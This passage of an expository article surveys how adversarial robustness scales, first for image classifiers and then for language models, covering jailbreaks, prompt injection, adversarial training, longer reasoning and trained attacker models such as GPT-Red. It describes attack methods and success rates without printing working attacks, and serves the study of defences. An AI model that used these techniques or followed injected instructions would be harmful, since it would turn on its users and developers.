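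The same two networks still led the rankings in June 2026, according to Wang. Bunzel reports a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 75.3%, for another network, MeanSparse, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.1%, probably because a stronger attack lowered its AutoAttack score. In July 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries published after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have moved on.

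### The scaling law for adversarial training

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.7% comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether robust accuracy was so far below 100% simply because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. To find out, they adversarially trained convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula that predicts the loss $L$ on a mixture of clean and attacked test images:

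$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+F)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is the Fréchet distance between generated and real images. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments, including $\varepsilon$, which is not the perturbation budget here. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The last term is a floor that better images can lower but scale cannot. The floor is 0.56 for one of the best generators and 0.48 for perfect images ($F=0$).

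The best way to use more compute is to increase the network and the data at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, the network should have about nine times as many parameters and train on about eleven times as many images. By this standard, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and it did better (71.6% against 70.7%).

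The outlook for further scaling is much worse. The formula implies that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited compute. After $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, the predicted loss is 0.53, and all further scaling could lower it by only another 0.05. Reaching the level the team estimated for people would take about $10^{30}$ operations, which is several hundred million times the compute used to set the record and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

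The $10^{30}$ figure is better understood as a measure of how inefficient one method is than as a forecast. It extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes that the architecture and training method never improve.

### Attacked pictures that also fool people

A ceiling at 90% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members tried to classify them without a time limit, as did GPT-4.

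On average, the three people got about 64% right, and each did at least 21% worse than on the original versions. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers gave the correct answer and no person gave it with high confidence. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse after the attack.

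A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target. By the usual definition, an image that no competent person would label correctly is not an adversarial example, and a network could get it right only by guessing or by using something people cannot see. Without the 727 invalid images, the record network scores 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. Those images account for roughly a quarter of the network's distance from 100%, but the gap between the network and people is about 17 percentage points with or without them.

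The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human estimate may be partly luck. Only three people took part, all from the research team. The network is 93.7% accurate on clean images, so it got 632 of the 2,629 images wrong even before the attack, and some of those may be hard for anyone. The images were also chosen to fool the network, not people. An attack aimed at people might make more of the other 7,371 unrecognisable, so the human figure could be too high. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and the same budget might have a different effect on larger ones.

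### Larger networks without adversarial training

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied what scale does under ordinary training. They tested 36 published networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and measured how often an altered picture fooled a network that had classified the original correctly. They averaged this failure rate over six kinds of change:

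- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture
- a second, more flexible family of such patterns
- changes that use objects from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes
- common corruptions, such as noise and blur
- changes of style, such as drawings and other artistic versions of the object

The average failure rate fell steadily with the number of parameters $N$:

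$$\text{failure rate (\%)}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}N$$

For a network with 25 million parameters, $\log_{10}N$ is about 7.4, so the predicted failure rate is $141.18-99.06$, or about 42%. For 1.1 billion parameters it is about 20%. Each tenfold increase in size lowers the predicted rate by about 13 percentage points. The line cannot continue forever, since it would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters. Individual networks can also be far from the line. DINOv2-G, with 1.1 billion parameters, failed only 10.3% of the time.

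More data seemed to help much less. A tenfold increase lowered the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points, but larger networks usually train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, data accounted for only 0.5 points and size for 12.5. Careful selection of the images seemed to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G trained on 142 million curated images and slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many.

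These changes are much weaker than optimised attacks because nobody used a network's gradients to design them or searched for the most damaging ones. The failure rate is therefore an average over altered pictures, and what ordinary training minimises is much closer to that average than to the worst case. For example, the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard classifies 73.5% of corrupted images correctly but none under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger networks cope better with unfamiliar pictures, but their results do not suggest that size alone protects against an attacker who can compute gradients.

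### Attacks absent from training

Adversarial training also has an uneven effect on image changes that were not part of training. Croce and colleagues give the example of dense artificial fog, where a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly and three networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, unlike the small, separate pixel changes made by $L_\infty$ attacks. Across many kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training helps on average. One network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for the standard network, although methods designed for corruptions do better.

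Robustness under one norm also poorly predicts robustness under another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across norms for ten networks from the $L_\infty$ leaderboard.

Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary ResNet-50 networks on pictures overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks could then handle patterns of other shapes, sizes and orientations, but not patterns in new colours. On one severe pattern that none of the networks had trained on, a fine-tuned network came close to the accuracy of six human participants, which stayed above 93% at every strength of the pattern. Training on a few examples can therefore protect a network against a whole family of changes, but the family may be narrower than a person would expect. KataGo's developers had the same difficulty with rings of stones in Go.

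### Inefficient or misspecified

The networks behind the rise from 44% to 74% did not use standard training, so the rise does not show that standard training is sound and just needs time. The conventionally trained networks on the leaderboard still score 0.0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures but remains easy to fool. More data and compute have not made conventionally trained networks robust to optimised attacks, so training on average loss still looks misspecified.

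If the scaling law is right, adversarial training is extremely inefficient rather than misspecified for handling small pixel changes, because more compute and better images would eventually bring it close to the human estimate. People presumably reach this level with far less computation, so a learner with a better inductive bias should be able to as well. The gains that came with newer architectures on ImageNet fit this view, as does the value of generated images, which help a network learn more from the photographs it already has.

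But extra compute does not correct a bad choice of permitted perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. In those cases, the objective rewards the network for answering "horse" when a person can no longer see a horse in the image.

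## How robustness has scaled in language models

To train an image classifier against attacks, researchers must choose a perturbation budget, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. Text has no natural budget. Adding a single token (a word or word fragment) such as "not" can reverse a message's meaning, while a complete rewrite can leave it unchanged. An attacker can also write the whole message instead of altering someone else's. Researchers therefore usually measure a language model's robustness by how often attacks succeed, or by how many attempts, hours, dollars or arithmetic operations a successful attack takes.

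Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that developers can use a safety policy to determine whether a particular message breaks the rules, but nobody can search efficiently through every message that might. This makes adversarial training harder, because developers train against the attacks they know and attackers then find new ones.

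### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other material the model reads while working for someone else.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) traces jailbreaks partly to conflicting training goals, which would mean that the training objective is wrong. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary conversation, so a model can do well on all of them without learning which should take priority when an unusual message makes them conflict.

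But the goals conflict on every harmful topic, and some topics are much better defended than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing for the British government, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the difference to the effort companies put into a few categories. Refusal training in one area evidently doesn't carry over well to others, which suggests gaps in data coverage or a poor inductive bias.

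Some jailbreaks may also reflect an unavoidable limit. A student and a criminal can ask the same chemistry question in the same words, and no human or machine could tell from the text alone which of them should get an answer.

A simpler explanation for prompt injection may be that the fault lies in the design of the system rather than in how the model learns. If a model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one stream of tokens, nothing marks which part carries authority. Some current systems do mark authority, however. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's scheme, which labels each input with a privilege level, from system instructions at the top to tool outputs at the bottom. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the higher levels. The models still have to learn to follow the labels, and they sometimes treat untrusted text as if it had a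 higher level than it does. Labels also can't settle every case, because people often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as installation steps.

### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to attack, using two model families. The Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, share one design and one training set of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, are newer and were trained on far more text.

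The researchers turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. The attacks added a short string of tokens to each message. The researchers counted only messages that a model had handled correctly before the attack, so that weak models' ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

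Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On film reviews, an attack that fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time fooled the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when models had to judge which of two words was longer. Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. But larger chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' earlier safety training.

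In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked the current model, added the attacked messages to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of clean and attacked messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean messages stayed the same or improved, whereas robust image classifiers usually lose some accuracy on clean images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required much more.

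The adversarial training did not always carry over to small changes in the attack. The models had trained against strings at the end of a message. When the string came about nine-tenths of the way through instead, larger models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the start, no model resisted it reliably. An irrelevant string is irrelevant to a person wherever it appears, so this failure points to inductive bias. KataGo had a similar problem in Go, where it struggled with new kinds of ring after iterated adversarial training.

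Howe and colleagues then compared the two sides' spending. They calculated how much compute $A$ an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of messages after the defender has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the results lie close to straight lines with slope $s$, which means that

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

The slope was below 1 at every model size in the main comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.8. If the defender doubles $D$, the attacker needs $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74, times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If both sides double their compute ten times, each uses 1,024 times as much as before, but the attacker needs only $2^8=256$ times as much to keep that rate. The attacker then has four times the compute needed and will succeed more than 2% of the time.

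A slope shows how fast each side's compute grows, but not which side uses more to begin with. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of a Pythia model's original training compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. The attack used a tenth as much compute as that training, but it had to spend that on a single message, while the defender trained once to protect every message.

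Larger models also improved the defender's position relative to the attacker's, partly because every attack has to run the model repeatedly, which takes more compute when the model is bigger. If this trend continues, a defender who increases both model size and adversarial training could eventually gain the advantage. That is an extrapolation from one kind of attack and one kind of defence, tested on models far smaller than today's best.

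### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them spend more compute on those steps. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether the extra compute makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust. They did no adversarial training for these tests, and on text tasks they gave the models no special advice about attacks.

Longer reasoning worked best when the right answer was unambiguous. In one set of tests, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker controlled and used to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although in some cases it rose first. In another test, a model answered questions using web pages that contained injected instructions, and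 longer reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

Longer reasoning helped much less with requests for harmful information, though it did improve resistance to a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks. When an attacking AI could rewrite each request and try again, up to 25 times, it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to ambiguity. The attacker soon removed any sign of harmful intent, and answering the new request might not break the model's rules. The test still counted the attack as a success if the answer contained information relevant to the original request.

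Forty human attackers also needed more attempts per success when the model reasoned for longer, averaging 11.0 at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team retried successful prompts at other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling the number of attempts needed is a useful gain, but modest compared with the fall to zero in the arithmetic tests.

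In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and the share of tests in which it protected secrets in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

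The prompts in the injection test told the models to ignore instructions in the data, so QwQ-32B had the information it needed even when it failed. Longer reasoning helped it use that information, without any retraining. This counts against explaining prompt injection entirely by the lack of a mark showing which text has authority. It also suggests that part of the weakness lies in how a model applies rules it already has.

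Longer reasoning brings weaknesses of its own. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker can sometimes get a model to reason less than it should. They also found that unusually long reasoning often went with more successful attacks, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Wu and colleagues point to another danger when outsiders can read the reasoning. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is

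$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$, the chance of failure per token, is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. In the paper's tests, one 14-billion-parameter model kept injected content out of its reasoning in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% at 16,000. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password leaked in the reasoning is a breach, but an injected command that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm.

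The gains were also small for images. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of o1 photographs with perturbations designed to fool a different model. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that even the largest amount of reasoning shown lowered the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. They suggest that a model can't follow an instruction to resist an attack that has already corrupted its reading of the input.

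To test this, McDonald and colleagues took three related models that answer questions about images: one with no adversarial training, one with some and one with extensive training. Each model had to describe a picture that contained hostile text, while an attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat that text. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore text in the picture. This made the most robust model much harder to attack but made no clear difference to the middle model, and the attack on the least robust model still succeeded. In another experiment, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little robustness from longer reasoning until the researchers adversarially trained the part that processes images. Reasoning therefore adds to the robustness that training provides against pixel attacks, but cannot replace it.

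### Training an attacker and a defender together

Wallace and colleagues changed how models are trained, rather than how long they reason, and used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They reward the attacker, a language model called GPT-Red, for causing genuine failures, such as a successful prompt injection, and reward the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their assigned task. This setup is closer to Mądry and colleagues' worst-case objective than to the ordinary self-play of Go programs.

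In a smaller controlled experiment, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily during training. It rose faster and finished higher than it did against an attacker model that did not learn.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It used the weaker half of a set of attacks for training and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one data set from each type of task and all of agentic coding. Robustness on these held-out tests climbed above 50% during training and reached 89% on the best of them. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of difficult attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. That earlier model had been trained to respect privilege levels, but not against attackers like GPT-Red.

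The team also recreated the scenarios of a 2025 public prompt injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, and none of the original human-written attacks worked, though those had been aimed at older models. GPT-Red could send trial attacks to GPT-5.6 and learn from the replies, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Tseng and colleagues did with Go programs, would show much more clearly how far its robustness extends beyond GPT-Red's attacks.

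That familiarity matters because attackers tend to settle on a few strategies. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on one narrow class of attacks, and a defender trained against it could score well by learning to recognise that class. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. After one run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, images and long conversations, so the results are mainly evidence about prompt injection in text.

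### Robustness beside capability

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. The table shows the report's measures of capability and robustness side by side. A universal jailbreak is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
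| Success on software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Just over 10% (early 2024) | About 50% (2025) |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours (a system released six months later) |
| Systems in which testers found a universal jailbreak | All | All |

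The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is about fortyfold. The length of cybersecurity task that models could complete doubled about every eight months, so it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 over the same six months. The two measures are too different to compare directly, and the fortyfold rise is between just two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. But it shows that robustness can improve quickly where a company works on it.

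General capability seems to contribute little to robustness. In a public competition to attack AI agents, the systems' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks ($R^2=0.097$). The companies' safety efforts also differed, so this result does not isolate the effect of capability, but it agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that increasing size alone does not reliably improve robustness. Davies credits the large gains to targeted investment in safety training and in separate classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs. These classifiers can make a system much safer without improving what the model itself has learned.

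The best systems seem to have improved further in 2026, but unevenly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from GPT-6.2 Astra.

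If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 12 tries against Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests may fail every time, a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, and a company can close an account after a few suspicious messages.

### If attacks cost more but never stop working

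A steady rise in the cost of attacks is compatible with a success rate that never reaches zero. Howe and colleagues found that the success rate $\rho$ rises smoothly with the attacker's compute $\kappa$, and they summarise the trend with straight-line fits of this form:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{\,b}\,\kappa^{\,a}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. A better defence changes them, but the formula gives some chance of success for any amount of compute above zero. If $a$ is 0.5, again an assumed value, raising the success rate from 2% to 50% takes about 2,400 times as much compute. That would deter many attackers, but at a 2% success rate, one message in 50 already succeeds.

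Whether such a defence is good enough depends on how much attackers gain from a success and how often they can reuse the attack. An attacker who plants an injection on a popular website may reach thousands of agents with one attack. A universal jailbreak takes much less work to copy than to find. The testers needed only 10 minutes for the first system in the table because the attack was already public. A company can block a known jailbreak on a model it hosts, but not on copies of a model that people have downloaded. Hours of expert time may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to attack, since GPT-Red already finds successful injections in more of the competition's scenarios than the human attackers did.

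A rise in the effort needed to attack a model would not by itself settle whether its training is misspecified. Larger models trained in the usual way have gained capability much faster than robustness, so general training still looks misspecified for this purpose. Training against attacks does better, but the effort needed to attack these models could rise for two reasons. A model might learn the general rule that text from a stranger carries no authority, and apply it more and more reliably. Adversarial training would then be inefficient, as the scaling law suggests it is for images. Or a model might learn a growing list of attacks, so that each new one takes longer to find but works as well as ever once found. Testing models on kinds of attack they have never trained on would give the clearest evidence. GPT-5.6's results on held-out tasks support the first explanation. Howe and colleagues'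 models failed when a familiar string moved to the start of the message, which supports the second.
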